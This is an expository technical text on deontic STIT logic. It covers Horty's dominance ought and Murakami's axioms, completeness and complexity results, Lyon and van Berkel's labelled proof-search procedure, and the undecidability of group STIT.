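*Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (Murakami 2004) added Horty's obligation operators to this system. The slides of a later talk, *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami 2007), list the additions: axioms that make each O_i a normal operator, axioms for its interaction with the other operators, and an axiom for identity between agents, which is unnecessary if every agent has just one name. Van Berkel and Lyon, who built their temporal logic on Murakami's, write the axioms for O_i as follows. The last column gives a check of each axiom in the relational models.

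| Axiom | Meaning | Why it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| O_i(p → q) → (O_i p → O_i q) | Duties include what follows from them | If p → q and p are true throughout I_i, so is q |
| □p → O_i p | Whatever is settled is obligatory | I_i contains only possible worlds (D1) |
| O_i p → ◇[i]p | Ought implies can | I_i contains a whole cell (D2, D3), and p is true throughout it |
| ◇O_i p → □O_i p | Duties do not depend on what anyone does | I_i is the same from every world |
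| □([i]p → [i]q) → (O_i p → O_i q) | If every choice that guarantees p guarantees q, a duty to see to p brings a duty to see to q | Every cell in I_i guarantees p, and therefore q (D3) |

In Murakami's language, the deontic operator applies only to formulas about an agent's action, because duty makes sense only in connection with action. This restriction matters little, since O_i p and O_i[i]p are provably equivalent. The last axiom in the table lets us derive O_i[i]p from O_i p, because [i]p → [i][i]p is a theorem. The converse follows from [i]p → p and the first axiom.

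The axioms also exclude conflicts between different agents' duties. If O_1 p and O_2 ¬p were both true, "ought implies can" would give ◇[1]p and ◇[2]¬p, and the axioms for choice already rule out that combination.

The axioms must also hold in models with values, where an agent may have infinitely many choices and no optimal one. "Ought implies can" is easy to check. When O_i p is true, either every choice guarantees p, or some choice does not and Horty's definition of O_i p requires another that does. In both cases, the agent can guarantee p.

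To prove the first axiom, suppose O_i p and O_i(p → q) are true, and take a choice that does not guarantee q. It must fail to guarantee either p or p → q. The two cases are similar, so suppose it fails to guarantee p. Then some choice K strictly dominates it, and K and all choices that weakly dominate K guarantee p. If all of these also guarantee p → q, they guarantee q, so K is the choice the definition requires. If one of them does not, some choice K′ strictly dominates that one, and K′ and all choices that weakly dominate K′ guarantee p → q. These choices also weakly dominate K, so they guarantee p and therefore q, and K′ is the choice the definition requires.

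### From a consistent formula to a finite model

To prove completeness, we take any formula that is not a theorem and find a model where it is false. Let A be the negation of that formula. A is *consistent*, meaning that we cannot derive a contradiction from it, and we need a model where A is true. Murakami constructed a finite one and found that it needs only the values 0 and 1. Such a construction can proceed in five steps.

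1. **Build worlds out of formulas.** Extend A to a consistent set of formulas that is maximal, so that adding any further formula would make it inconsistent. For every formula B, this set contains either B or ¬B, so it describes a world completely. The worlds of the model are all the maximal consistent sets that agree with this one about what is settled.
2. **Define the cells and the acceptable worlds.** Two worlds are in the same cell of agent i if they contain the same formulas of the form [i]B. A world is in I_i if it contains every B for which O_i B is in the original set.
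3. **Check the conditions.** Each condition on the models follows from the axioms. To check D3, let v be in I_i and let u be in the same cell of agent i. If the original set contains O_i B, it also contains O_i[i]B, so [i]B is in v. Then [i]B is also in u, and so is B. Therefore u is in I_i as well. A formula is true at a world exactly when the world contains it, so A is true in this model, which completes the completeness proof.
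4. **Merge worlds.** The model is still infinite. List the subformulas of A, but replace each O_i B by [i]B, and merge the worlds that agree on the whole list. If A has length n, at most 2ⁿ worlds remain. Two merged worlds share a cell of agent i if they agree on every listed formula of the form [i]B. The new I_i consists of all cells that contain a world from the old I_i.
5. **Assign values.** Give the value 1 to worlds acceptable for every agent and 0 to all others. The previous section showed that the optimal cells are then exactly those inside I_i.

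The merging extends Balbiani and colleagues' filtration for STIT to obligation. The extension works because step 4 replaces O_i B with [i]B. Suppose O_i B is true and a new cell in I_i contains a world w. Then w agrees on [i]B with some world from the old I_i, where [i]B is true, so B is true at w. We can leave O_i B off the list because it has the same truth value at every world and so cannot separate two worlds.

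Murakami notes that the construction depends on the independence of agents. Without independence, there might be no world acceptable for every agent. Every world would then get the value 0, no choice would dominate another, and the only obligations left would be those about what is settled. Missing worlds can also create dominance. In an example from Murakami's slides, neither of a person's two job options dominates the other until we delete some worlds. One option then dominates, but only because some combinations of the agents' choices no longer contain a world.

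The bound of 2ⁿ worlds makes the logic decidable, as it did for SDL, because an algorithm can check a formula in every relational model up to that size.

### A counter-model with two worlds

We can apply the method to O_i p → [i]p, which means that an agent does whatever it ought to do. A counter-model must make O_i p true and [i]p false at some world.

The list for step 4 contains only p and [i]p, since [i]p also replaces O_i p. A world could fit one of three descriptions:

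- p and [i]p are both true.
- p is true and [i]p is false.
- p and [i]p are both false.

The fourth combination is impossible because [i]p implies p. Acceptable worlds must fit the first description, and the world where the formula fails must fit one of the others. A model with two worlds is enough:

| World | p | Agent i's choice cell | Acceptable for i? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | true | {v} | yes | 1 |
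| w | false | {w} | no | 0 |

At w, O_i p is true because p is true at v, the only world acceptable for i. But [i]p is false at w, since p is false there. Horty's definition gives the same result because choosing {v} leads to 1 and choosing {w} to 0, so {v} strictly dominates {w}. If there are other agents, we can give each of them a single cell containing both worlds and make both worlds acceptable for that agent. Every combination of choices is still possible, so independence holds.

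The method finds no counter-model to O_i p → ◇[i]p, so it classifies the formula as valid. A counter-model would need an acceptable world, and [i]p would have to be true there because O_i p is true. But then ◇[i]p would be true too.

### Good, bad and nothing in between

As Murakami's slides explain, Horty's models allow any real number as a value, so they can represent second-best and third-best outcomes. But every consistent formula is true in some model where the only values are 0 and 1. The two kinds of model therefore validate the same formulas, and no axiom in this language can express a fact about third-best outcomes.

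The example of the two hospital robots shows what is lost. When their medicines worked well together, both robots ought to give them. Step 5 replaces the values as follows.

| | Original value | 0–1 value |
|---|---|---|
| Both give | 10 | 1 |
| Only robot 2 gives | 7 | 0 |
| Only robot 1 gives | 4 | 0 |
| Neither gives | 0 | 0 |

Every formula keeps its truth value at every world, but the new values no longer distinguish a partly treated patient from an untreated one. When the medicines were dangerous in combination, the original values of the four worlds were 1, 7, 4 and 0. Both choices were optimal for both robots, so all four worlds get the new value 1, and the best outcome now has the same value as the worst.

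The same thing happens when there are infinitely many choices. The agent in the previous section who names a number ought to exceed every bound, and no number does. But a single formula can express only finitely many of these duties, so it can be true in a finite model.

Murakami adds that the same axioms are complete if each agent has its own values. This is relevant to Bartha's objection that all agents in Horty's models share one scale of values. If the bookmaker and the gambler value the outcomes differently, what each of them ought to do changes, but the valid formulas stay the same. The axioms remain valid because the definition of O_i uses only agent i's values, and they remain complete because shared values are a special case of separate ones. Therefore, even agents with opposed interests can always fulfil all their duties together.

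### How hard the decision is

For STIT without obligation, Balbiani and colleagues determined the complexity of satisfiability. It is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more.

With one agent, any formula that is true in some model is also true in a model whose number of worlds is at most quadratic in the formula's length. To get this smaller model, we keep one world where the formula is true, one world for each possibility the formula requires, and, in each remaining cell, one world for each thing the agent fails to guarantee there.

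The same selection does not work for two agents because independence may require further worlds. If we keep ten rows and ten columns of the table, we must keep a world in each of the 100 boxes, and those worlds may require new examples from other rows and columns. Filtration still limits the model to 2ⁿ worlds, so an algorithm can guess a model within that limit and check it, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

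Balbiani and colleagues show that the problem is also NEXPTIME-hard. They observe that two-agent STIT is the same logic as S5 × S5, whose models are tables of rows and columns. Marx had already shown that S5 × S5 is NEXPTIME-hard. Adding agents does not make the problem easier, because we can give each extra agent a single choice.

With two or more agents, then, neither satisfiability nor validity has a polynomial-time algorithm.

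### Obligation adds no complexity

Adding obligation operators does not make the logic harder to decide, because we can replace them with a new letter g_i for each agent i, read as "agent i's choice is acceptable".

Defining obligation through necessity and a special constant is an old idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the Andersonian-Kangerian reduction, after Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger. In Kanger's version, Op means □(d → p), where d stands for "all normative demands are met". Anderson used a constant for violation instead. Lokhorst (2008) axiomatized the obligations that result when Op is defined as ¬p → V, where V stands for violation, in relevant logic, which has a stricter conditional. The version for O_i below is this report's own derivation.

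Take a formula A in the language with obligations. Replace every O_i B in it by □(g_i → B), starting with the innermost ones, and call the result A*. Then add two conditions for each agent i:

- ◇g_i (some choice is acceptable), and
- □(g_i → [i]g_i) (if one world in a cell is acceptable, the whole cell is).

We claim that A is satisfiable exactly when A*, together with these conditions, is satisfiable in STIT without obligation.

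Suppose first that A is true in a relational model with obligations. Let g_i be true at exactly the worlds in I_i. Then ◇g_i is true by D2, and □(g_i → [i]g_i) is true by D3. O_i B and □(g_i → B) are each true exactly when B is true throughout I_i, so they have the same truth value at every world, and A* is true wherever A is.

Conversely, suppose A* and the conditions are true in a STIT model without obligations. Let I_i be the set of worlds where g_i is true. The two conditions ensure D2 and D3, and D1 holds because I_i contains only worlds of the model. A and A* again have the same truth value, so A is true where A* is.

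The replacement adds only a few symbols for each obligation operator, so the translated formula is not much longer than the original. Satisfiability with obligations is therefore in NP for one agent and in NEXPTIME for two or more. It is also at least as hard as satisfiability without obligations. Every formula of STIT is also a formula of the larger language, and we can turn any STIT model into one with obligations by making all its worlds acceptable. So the problem is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more, just as it is without obligations.

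The deliberative stit is defined as [i]p ∧ ◇¬p, which contains p twice, so replacing ten nested operators with their definitions produces 1,024 copies of the innermost formula. Balbiani and colleagues avoided this by introducing a new letter for each subformula and adding conditions that make the two equivalent. Obligation does not need this step because its definition, □(g_i → p), contains p only once.

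One practical consequence is that a program that decides STIT can also decide Horty's logic after this translation.

### Limiting the number of choices

So far, agents could have any number of choices. Belnap, Perloff and Xu considered limiting this number, partly because of "busy choosers", agents that make infinitely many choices in a finite period. In some STIT logics, such agents violate the principle that refraining from refraining amounts to doing.

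Lyon's thesis, *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications*, treats obligation with and without a limit as a single family of logics, one for each number n of agents and each limit k. According to Lyon and van Berkel, it provides a sound and complete axiomatization for every logic in the family. To impose a limit of k, one adds a schema for each agent. If k is 2, the schema is

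(◇[i]p ∧ ◇(¬p ∧ [i]q)) → (p ∨ q).

The antecedent requires one cell where p is true throughout and a different cell where q is true throughout. If the agent has only two cells, p or q is therefore true everywhere. For Jade, the cyclist, p could be "Jade keeps left" and q "Jade keeps right". If she could also stop, the schema would fail for this p and q. For larger k, the antecedent describes k different cells in the same way, and the consequent has k disjuncts.

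When k is 1, agents have no real choice, and the schema reduces to ◇[i]p → p. Everything an agent sees to, or ought to see to, is already settled. When k is 2, an agent with a duty it could violate has exactly one acceptable choice.

Worlds that share a cell before filtration still share one afterwards, so filtration cannot increase the number of cells and the limit still holds. The logics with limited choice are therefore decidable too.

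A fixed limit on the number of choices makes these logics easier to decide. With n agents and at most k choices each, there are at most kⁿ combinations of choices. We can keep one world for each combination and then add the worlds that the formula requires as examples, as we did for a single agent. No new combinations can arise, so the selection stops. The model's size is polynomial in the length of the formula, and satisfiability is NP-complete. But kⁿ grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten robots with four choices each already have over a million combinations, so this result is most useful for small teams.

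### Ten versions of "ought implies can"

Changing the axioms for obligation produces other logics. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* formalizes ten readings of "ought implies can" from the philosophical literature and gives a sound and complete proof system for each resulting logic. The paper first appeared in 2021, in the proceedings of the DEON conference on deontic logic.

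The table lists the ten readings and whether each is valid in Murakami's logic. In the last column, every O_i in the formula stands for the *deliberative ought*, which van Berkel and Lyon define as O_i p ∧ ◇¬p. This definition excludes duties that nobody could violate.

| What ought implies | Formula | Murakami's logic | Deliberative ought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | O_i p → ¬O_i ¬p | valid | valid |
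| Actual possibility | O_i p → ◇p | valid | valid |
| Ability | O_i p → ◇[i]p | valid | valid |
| Violability | O_i p → ◇¬p | not valid | valid |
| Refrainability | O_i p → ◇[i]¬[i]p | not valid | valid |
| Opportunity | O_i p → (◇p ∧ ◇¬p) | not valid | valid |
| Ability and opportunity | O_i p → (◇[i]p ∧ ◇p ∧ ◇¬p) | not valid | valid |
| Control | O_i p → (◇[i]p ∧ ◇[i]¬p) | not valid | not valid |
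| Being normatively possible | O_i p → O_i ◇p | valid | not valid |
| Being normatively able | O_i p → O_i ◇[i]p | valid | not valid |

Adding any of the five readings that are not valid in Murakami's logic as an axiom would make the logic inconsistent. Since p ∨ ¬p is settled, □p → O_i p makes it obligatory. Violability would then make its negation possible, which is a contradiction, and the other four readings fail for the same reason. A logic can adopt one of these readings only if it does not make settled facts obligatory. The deliberative ought meets this condition.

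Control is too strong even for the deliberative ought. Suppose either of the two robots can give a patient the same medicine, and robot 1 ought to see to it that the patient gets it. Robot 1 can ensure this by giving the medicine. But if it withholds the medicine, robot 2 may still give it, so robot 1 cannot ensure that the patient goes without. Under Control, robot 1 would therefore have no such duty, just because robot 2 could also give the medicine. The two normative readings fail for the deliberative ought because whether p is possible is already settled, so no agent could violate a duty to make p possible.

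The letter g_i makes it easy to compare the logics that keep □p → O_i p. If O_i p means □(g_i → p), the condition on g_i determines which readings hold:

- **◇g_i** gives actual possibility, but not ability. Let g_i be true only where the gambler wins. The gambler then ought to win and may possibly win, but has no choice that guarantees it.
- **◇[i]g_i** gives ability, since at least one whole cell is acceptable. But O_i p no longer implies O_i[i]p, because another cell may be only partly acceptable.
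- **◇g_i ∧ □(g_i → [i]g_i)** gives Murakami's logic, where every cell is either wholly acceptable or wholly unacceptable.

Each condition is a short formula of STIT, so all three logics are decidable and have the same complexity as STIT without obligation.

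## Deciding a formula by proof search

The finite-model argument shows that Horty's logic is decidable, but the procedure it gives is impractical. As with SDL, the size bound allows far too many models for an algorithm to check them all. The search may happen to find a counter-model early if the formula is invalid, but it must cover every model within the bound if the formula is valid. The only result is then that no counter-model was found, so anyone who doubts the answer has to repeat the search.

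Proof search instead starts from the formula, assuming it is false at some world and deriving what else must hold in such a model. It adds a world only when required. If every possibility leads to a contradiction, the record of the search is a proof. If one possibility has no contradiction and nothing is left to derive, the record describes a counter-model. A simple program can check either result, and a person can read it. Lyon and van Berkel designed a procedure of this kind for the dominance ought, with or without a limit on the number of choices.

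### Sequents and labels

The procedure uses a *sequent calculus*, a proof system that Gerhard Gentzen introduced in 1935. A sequent has the form A₁, …, Aₘ ⇒ B₁, …, Bₖ and means that if all the formulas on the left hold, at least one on the right holds. The rules build complex formulas from their parts, so a search can apply them backwards to break a formula into those parts.

Backward proof search is much harder in axiom systems. To derive q by modus ponens, one needs some p such that p and p → q are both theorems, and nothing in q indicates which p to try. In an *analytic* sequent calculus, every formula in a proof is a subformula of the conclusion, so a backward search involves only finitely many formulas.

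For many modal logics, Gentzen's original sequents are not expressive enough to give an analytic calculus. *Labelled* sequents add names for worlds. The labels w, u, v and so on stand for worlds of a relational model, and the left side of the sequent contains statements about how these worlds are related:

- R_i wu means that w and u lie in the same choice cell of agent i.
- I_i u means that u is acceptable for agent i.

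The right side contains labelled formulas such as w : p, which means that p is true at w. Here is a small example:

I_i u ⇒ w : P_i p, u : ¬p

This sequent is valid. If u is acceptable for agent i, then either p is true at u, which makes P_i p true at every world, or p is false at u.

In a backward search, it helps to read a sequent as describing a possible counter-model in which everything on the left holds and every formula on the right is false.

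### The rules and what they encode

Lyon and van Berkel write every formula so that negation appears only directly in front of propositional letters. For example, ¬O_i p becomes P_i ¬p, ¬[i]p becomes ⟨i⟩¬p, and A → B becomes ¬A ∨ B. They therefore don't need separate rules for negation.

The calculus first appeared in *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications*. It turns each truth condition into a rule, and the table gives these rules as backward steps. "Add" means to put a formula on the right side, or on the left if it is a statement about cells or acceptability.

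| Rule | Backward step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| id | Close the branch if u : p and u : ¬p are both on the right | p and ¬p cannot both be false at u |
| ∨ | From w : A ∨ B, add w : A and w : B | Both parts of a false disjunction are false |
| ∧ | From w : A ∧ B, open one branch with w : A and another with w : B | At least one part of a false conjunction is false |
| □ | From w : □A, add u : A for a new label u | A is false at some world |
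| ◇ | From w : ◇A, add u : A for any label u | A is false at every world |
| [i] | From w : [i]A, add R_i wu and u : A for a new label u | A is false somewhere in agent i's cell |
| ⟨i⟩ | From w : ⟨i⟩A and R_i wu, add u : A | A is false throughout agent i's cell |
| O_i | From w : O_i A, add I_i u and u : A for a new label u | A is false at some acceptable world |
| P_i | From w : P_i A and I_i u, add u : A | A is false at every acceptable world |

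Further rules encode the conditions on models from C1 to D3. They need no formula on the right to work on.

| Rule | Backward step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ref | Add R_i ww | C1: cells are equivalence classes |
| Euc | From R_i wu and R_i wv, add R_i uv | C1 |
| IOA | For labels w₁, …, wₙ, add R_1 w₁u, …, R_n wₙu for a new label u | C2: independence of agents |
| APC | For any k + 1 labels, open a branch for each pair and put that pair in one cell of agent i | C3: at most k choices |
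| D2 | Add I_i u for a new label u | D2: some world is acceptable |
| D3 | From I_i w and R_i wu, add I_i u | D3: acceptable cells are acceptable as a whole |

D1 has no rule of its own, since every label already stands for a possible world. APC takes a lot of computation because each application opens one branch for every pair among k + 1 labels, or k(k + 1)/2 branches. That makes three branches with two choices and ten with four.

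Each condition has its own rule, so changing the logic means adding or dropping rules. Dropping the rules for O_i, P_i, D2 and D3 leaves a calculus for STIT without obligation. Van Berkel and Lyon used related calculi in 2021 to work out which readings of "ought implies can" entail which others.

The calculus is sound, and it is complete even without the *cut* rule, which, like modus ponens, would require a search to guess a formula. Every rule is also *invertible*, meaning that if a sequent has a proof, so does every sequent that a backward step produces from it. A search can therefore apply the rules in any order and never has to undo a step.

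### A search that succeeds

The formula O_i p → ◇[i]p, "ought implies can", becomes P_i ¬p ∨ ◇[i]p. Lyon and van Berkel's derivation, read from the formula upwards, goes as follows. Suppose the formula is false at a world x.

1. By ∨, both P_i ¬p and ◇[i]p are false at x.
2. By D2, some world z is acceptable for agent i.
3. By ◇, since ◇[i]p is false, [i]p is false at z.
4. By [i], p is false at some world u in agent i's cell around z.
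5. By D3, u is acceptable too, because it shares a cell with z.
6. By P_i, since P_i ¬p is false and u is acceptable, ¬p is false at u.

Now p and ¬p are both false at u, so the branch closes. There are no other branches, so the supposition is impossible. The same lines, read from last to first, form a proof of the formula. The proof also shows that the principle depends on conditions D2 and D3.

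### A search that fails

The formula O_i p → [i]p, which means that agents do whatever they ought to do, becomes P_i ¬p ∨ [i]p. We can run the search with a single agent, in which case the independence condition adds no constraint.

| Rule | Added to the left | Added to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | w : P_i ¬p ∨ [i]p |
| Ref | R_i ww | |
| ∨ | | w : P_i ¬p, w : [i]p |
| D2 | I_i u | |
| Ref | R_i uu | |
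| P_i | | u : ¬p |
| [i] | R_i wv | v : p |
| Ref, Euc | R_i vv, R_i vw | |

Lyon and van Berkel call a sequent *stable* when no label has both p and ¬p on the right and no rule adds anything new. To turn a stable sequent into a model, we take its labels as worlds and copy the cells and the acceptable worlds from the left side. A letter p is true at a label exactly when ¬p appears there on the right.

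| World | p | Agent i's choice cell | Acceptable for i? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | false | {w, v} | no |
| v | false | {w, v} | no |
| u | true | {u} | yes |

At w, O_i p is true because p is true at u, the only acceptable world. But [i]p is false at w, because p is false at v. The formula is therefore invalid.

The previous section refuted the same formula with two worlds. The search produced a third because the rule for [i] introduced v as a new world where p is false, although it could have used w. A counter-model from a failed search is correct but may not be the smallest.

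### The order of the steps

The algorithm begins with the input formula at a label w₀ and repeats one cycle. It first looks for a label that has a formula and its negation on the right, in which case it closes the branch. If the sequent is stable, it stops and reports that the formula is invalid. Otherwise, it takes the first step that applies from this list:

1. Add statements about existing labels with Ref, Euc, D3 and, if there is a limit on choices, APC.
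2. Add formulas at existing labels with ∨, ∧, ◇, ⟨i⟩ and P_i.
3. Create new labels with □, O_i, D2, [i] and, last of all, IOA.

When a rule opens several branches, all of them must close before the algorithm can report a proof. A stable sequent in any branch is enough for a counter-model.

Because the rules are invertible, this order is a matter of convenience. Lyon and van Berkel group the rules by function to make the algorithm easier to reason about. Termination depends on the rules in the last group, because only finitely many additions are possible with the existing labels and finitely many subformulas.

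The rules for □ and O_i are easy to control. □A and O_i A each have the same truth value at every world, so the algorithm moves each such formula to w₀ before applying the rule. It then needs only one new label for each □ or O_i subformula. D2 likewise needs to provide only one acceptable world per agent. The algorithm still has to control the rules for independence and [i].

### Keeping independence under control

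Suppose there are two agents and two labels, w and u. IOA creates a label x that is in the same cell as w for agent 1 and in the same cell as u for agent 2. The rule itself doesn't prevent a search from applying it again to w and u, or to x, and so on forever.

A *junction* is a label that IOA creates, so named because it marks a place where the agents' cells cross. The algorithm does not apply IOA to a combination of cells that already has a junction, or to junctions themselves.

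The algorithm can leave the junctions out without missing any combination of cells, because for every agent, a junction lies in the cell of some ordinary label. For example, x is in agent 1's cell around w and in agent 2's cell around u. Any combination of cells that involves x is therefore also a combination of cells around ordinary labels, which the algorithm has already dealt with. With m ordinary labels and n agents, it needs at most mⁿ junctions, which is nine for three labels and two agents but 59,049 for three labels and ten agents.

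A junction can still require further worlds. If [1]A must be false at x, then A must be false at some world in agent 1's cell around x. The algorithm attaches the new label to w, which is in the same cell, so no chain of labels grows from a junction.

### A formula that keeps the search running

The rule for [i] can cause an endless search even when independence plays no part. Lyon and van Berkel demonstrate this with the formula ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q, which contains no obligations. The formula is invalid because it fails in a model with a single world where p and q are both false, but a search without further checks runs forever without finding such a model.

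If the formula is false, [1]p and [2]q are false at every world, so every new label inherits both requirements.

1. [1]p is false at w, so the search adds u₁ to agent 1's cell around w, with p false there.
2. [2]q is false at u₁, so it adds u₂ to agent 2's cell around u₁, with q false there.
3. [1]p is false at u₂, so it adds u₃ to agent 1's cell around u₂, with p false there.
4. [2]q is false at u₃, and the pattern repeats.

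Lyon and van Berkel's own version gives each agent at most two choices, but this limit doesn't stop the growth. When an agent has three cells, APC opens branches that merge two of them, and one of these branches merges the two older cells. The newest label is then still the only one in its cell, and the required world is still missing. An algorithm that follows such branches never returns to the other branches.

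### Blocking repeated labels

The remedy is to notice that u₃ repeats u₁. Exactly the same formulas (p, [1]p and [2]q) must be false at both labels, and neither label has been marked as acceptable for anyone. The search could therefore have built from u₁ anything it builds from u₃.

To detect this, the algorithm keeps a *generation tree*. The tree has w₀ at its root and records which label gave rise to which. Junctions do not appear in it. A label v *blocks* a later label u if

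- v is an ancestor of u in the tree, but not the root,
- v and u are marked as acceptable for the same agents, and
- the same formulas appear on the right for v and u.

If v blocks u, the algorithm does not apply the rule for [i] to u or any of its descendants. Lyon and van Berkel adapted the technique from procedures for grammar logics and for description logics, which are languages for defining concepts and the relations between them.

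The root cannot block anything because the labels for □ and O_i are its direct children. These labels stand for worlds that the counter-model must contain, such as an acceptable world where an alleged duty is not fulfilled.

When the algorithm reads off a counter-model, it leaves out the blocked labels and redirects their connections. If w shared a cell with u, and v blocks u, then w shares that cell with v instead. This can join cells that were separate during the search, so a formula ⟨i⟩A that must be false in one part of the joined cell must also be false in the other. The algorithm therefore uses a stronger ⟨i⟩ rule that adds both A and ⟨i⟩A at every label in the cell, so the requirement reaches the labels on the other side.

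### Correctness and termination

Lyon and van Berkel prove two theorems about the algorithm, for any number of agents and any limit on choices:

- **Correctness:** if the algorithm answers "valid", there is a proof in the calculus. If it answers "invalid", there is a finite counter-model.
- **Termination:** the algorithm halts on every formula.

The first half of correctness holds because every step is a rule of the calculus or a combination of rules, so a tree whose branches are all closed converts into a proof. For the second half, induction on formula length shows that every formula on the right of a stable sequent, including the input formula, is false at its label in the model.

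The termination proof first shows that the generation tree is finite. Each label has finitely many children because there are finitely many agents and finitely many subformulas that can create a label. Each path is finite because only finitely many combinations of formulas and acceptability are possible, so a label must eventually repeat an ancestor. Finitely many ordinary labels allow only finitely many junctions, and every step adds something new, so the search must terminate.

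There seems to be a gap in this argument when choice is unlimited. The algorithm does not apply the rule for [i] to a blocked label, but it does apply IOA to one, and the junction that results always counts as unblocked. Take ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q again, at the point where u₁ blocks u₃:

1. IOA creates a junction in agent 2's cell around u₃. Since [2]q is false there and the cell has no label with q on the right, the printed algorithm adds such a label, y, and attaches it to u₃.
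2. IOA creates a junction in agent 1's cell around y. Since [1]p is false there and the cell has no label with p on the right, the algorithm adds such a label and attaches it to y.
3. Agent 2's cell around this latest label again lacks a label with q on the right, and so on without end.

The tree keeps growing below u₃, but the proof assumes that a path stops at a blocked label. An obvious repair is to exclude blocked labels from IOA, though correctness would have to be checked again. The logic is still decidable, since this follows independently from Murakami's finite models.

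### Running time

Lyon and van Berkel state no bound on the running time, but their termination argument implies one. With s subformulas and n agents, a label can have up to 2^(s + n) combinations of formulas and acceptability. A path may be that long before a combination repeats, and a tree with paths of exponential length can contain a doubly exponential number of labels. Filtration needs at most exponentially many worlds, so on the published arguments, proof search has no worst-case advantage over it. Since the problem is NEXPTIME-hard for two or more agents, no refinement could make proof search polynomial.

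Proof search is most advantageous for formulas that need few worlds. The proof of "ought implies can" closed after six steps with three labels, and it covers models of any size.

Lyon and van Berkel point out that the search may produce a proof that is longer than necessary or includes premises it does not need. If a proof is meant to explain why an agent has a duty, an irrelevant premise is a defect even though the proof is correct. They also expect experts, not laypeople, to read these explanations.

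### Other procedures for STIT

Heinrich Wansing published a proof system for the deliberative stit in 2006. It uses *tableaux*, which are trees that break a formula down in search of a counter-model, much like the backward searches above. The system is complete, so every valid formula has a closed tableau, but on an invalid formula the tree may grow forever. It can therefore confirm that a formula is valid, as listing the theorems of an axiom system can, but it is not a decision procedure.

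In 2005, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded a natural deduction system for Horty's deontic logic in Athena, a computer system for writing and checking proofs. According to Lyon and van Berkel, the encoding allowed formal verification of proofs but did not provide a terminating proof search.

*Automating Agential Reasoning* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2019) gave the first terminating search. It presented labelled calculi for STIT with several agents and limited choice, but its search algorithm decided only the single-agent logics. With one agent, there is no independence condition to satisfy and no second agent's operator to alternate with, so the non-terminating pattern described above cannot arise.

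Sara Negri and Edi Pavlović published a labelled calculus for the deliberative stit with several agents in 2020, and aimed to prove decidability by terminating search. Their sequents describe moments and histories, so the calculus needs more rules than one for a single moment. In a footnote, Lyon and van Berkel object that the search is open to the same counter-example, ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q, because it lacks a loop check. They conjecture that a modified version of their own check would fix the search. Their criticism concerns only the search procedure, so the calculus still works as a system for writing proofs. Negri (2021), in *Alternative Axiomatization for Logics of Agency in a G3 Calculus*, describes the calculus as decidable and shows that it can derive an older set of axioms by Xu, but the article appeared three years before the criticism and so does not answer it.

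Lyon and van Berkel present their algorithm as 60 lines of pseudocode and list writing and evaluating theorem provers based on it as future work. They also leave open how to extend the calculus to time and knowledge. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) covers time, but it uses maximal consistent sets, as Murakami's completeness proof does, rather than backward search.

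## Where decidability fails: groups and quantified rules

Horty's logic is decidable, but it cannot express what several agents guarantee together, and it needs a separate formula for each agent a rule applies to. The designer of a hospital's robots would probably want to write both "robots 1 and 2 together ought to lift the patient" and "every robot ought to avoid injuring any human". Operators for groups make the logic undecidable when there are three or more agents. Quantifiers such as "every robot" can make it undecidable even with fewer agents.

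### What a group can guarantee

Suppose three committee members vote on a motion, which passes if at least two of them vote yes. All three vote yes. No single member sees to it that the motion passes, since the other two could have voted it down. But members 1 and 3 together do, because their two votes are enough whatever member 2 does.

Group STIT has an operator [J] for every set J of agents. N is the set of all agents, and [13] is the operator for the group of agents 1 and 3. The formula [J]p is true at a world w if p is true at every world that lies in the same choice cell as w for every agent in J. Adding agents to a group therefore never reduces what the group guarantees. The empty group fixes nobody's choice, so [∅]p means the same as □p.

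Group operators can express things that operators for individuals cannot. Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte, in *Expressivity Results for Deontic Logics of Collective Agency*, used the voting pattern above to prove that no formula about what individuals see to is equivalent to [13]p. They compared it with a second model, where member 3 has only one option and the motion passes if members 1 and 2 vote alike. In both models, every choice of every member leaves both results open, so formulas about individuals have the same truth values. But members 1 and 3 together can guarantee that the motion passes in the first model and not in the second.

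### A grid with one coordinate per agent

Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved in 2008 that satisfiability in group STIT is undecidable for three or more agents. Their proof translates another undecidable logic, S5ⁿ, into group STIT.

A model of S5³ is a three-dimensional grid whose points have coordinates (x₁, x₂, x₃). The logic has one operator per dimension. □₃p is true at a point if p is true at every point that differs from it at most in the third coordinate, and □₁ and □₂ work the same way for the other two. If each coordinate represents one agent's choice, then agent 1's choice cells are the slices of the grid with a fixed first coordinate, and independence holds because every combination of coordinates is a point.

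| Group operator | What the group fixes | What stays free | Equivalent in S5³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [12] | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ | □₃ |
| [13] | x₁ and x₃ | x₂ | □₂ |
| [23] | x₂ and x₃ | x₁ | □₁ |
| [2] | x₂ | x₁ and x₃ | □₃□₁ |

So the group "everyone except agent i" leaves only coordinate i free, and □ᵢ becomes the operator for that group. The last row illustrates a general law, [J ∩ K]p ↔ [J][K]p, which Herzig and Schwarzentruber derive from independence. Changing x₃ and then x₁ can reach every point with the same x₂, and these are the points agent 2 alone leaves open.

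This turns every model of S5ⁿ into a model of group STIT. The converse needs one more step, because a STIT model can contain several worlds where all agents make the same choices, whereas a grid has one point for each combination. The translation therefore adds a condition for each letter p in the formula:

□([N]p ↔ p).

It requires p to have the same truth value at all worlds where the agents make the same choices. Such worlds agree on every part of the translated formula, so merging them preserves its truth value, and the merged model is a grid. A formula of S5ⁿ is therefore satisfiable exactly when its translation, together with these conditions, is satisfiable in group STIT. An algorithm that decides satisfiability in group STIT would also decide it in S5ⁿ, which is undecidable for n ≥ 3.

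The threshold is easier to understand if we read S5³ as a part of first-order logic. A letter p corresponds to a predicate P(x₁, x₂, x₃), and □₁ to "for all x₁". Transitivity involves three objects at a time, so two variables are too few to express it. With three variables, formulas can force a model to be infinite. As *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) points out, group STIT lacks the finite model property because S5ⁿ lacks it, so the method used to prove Horty's logic decidable is not available.

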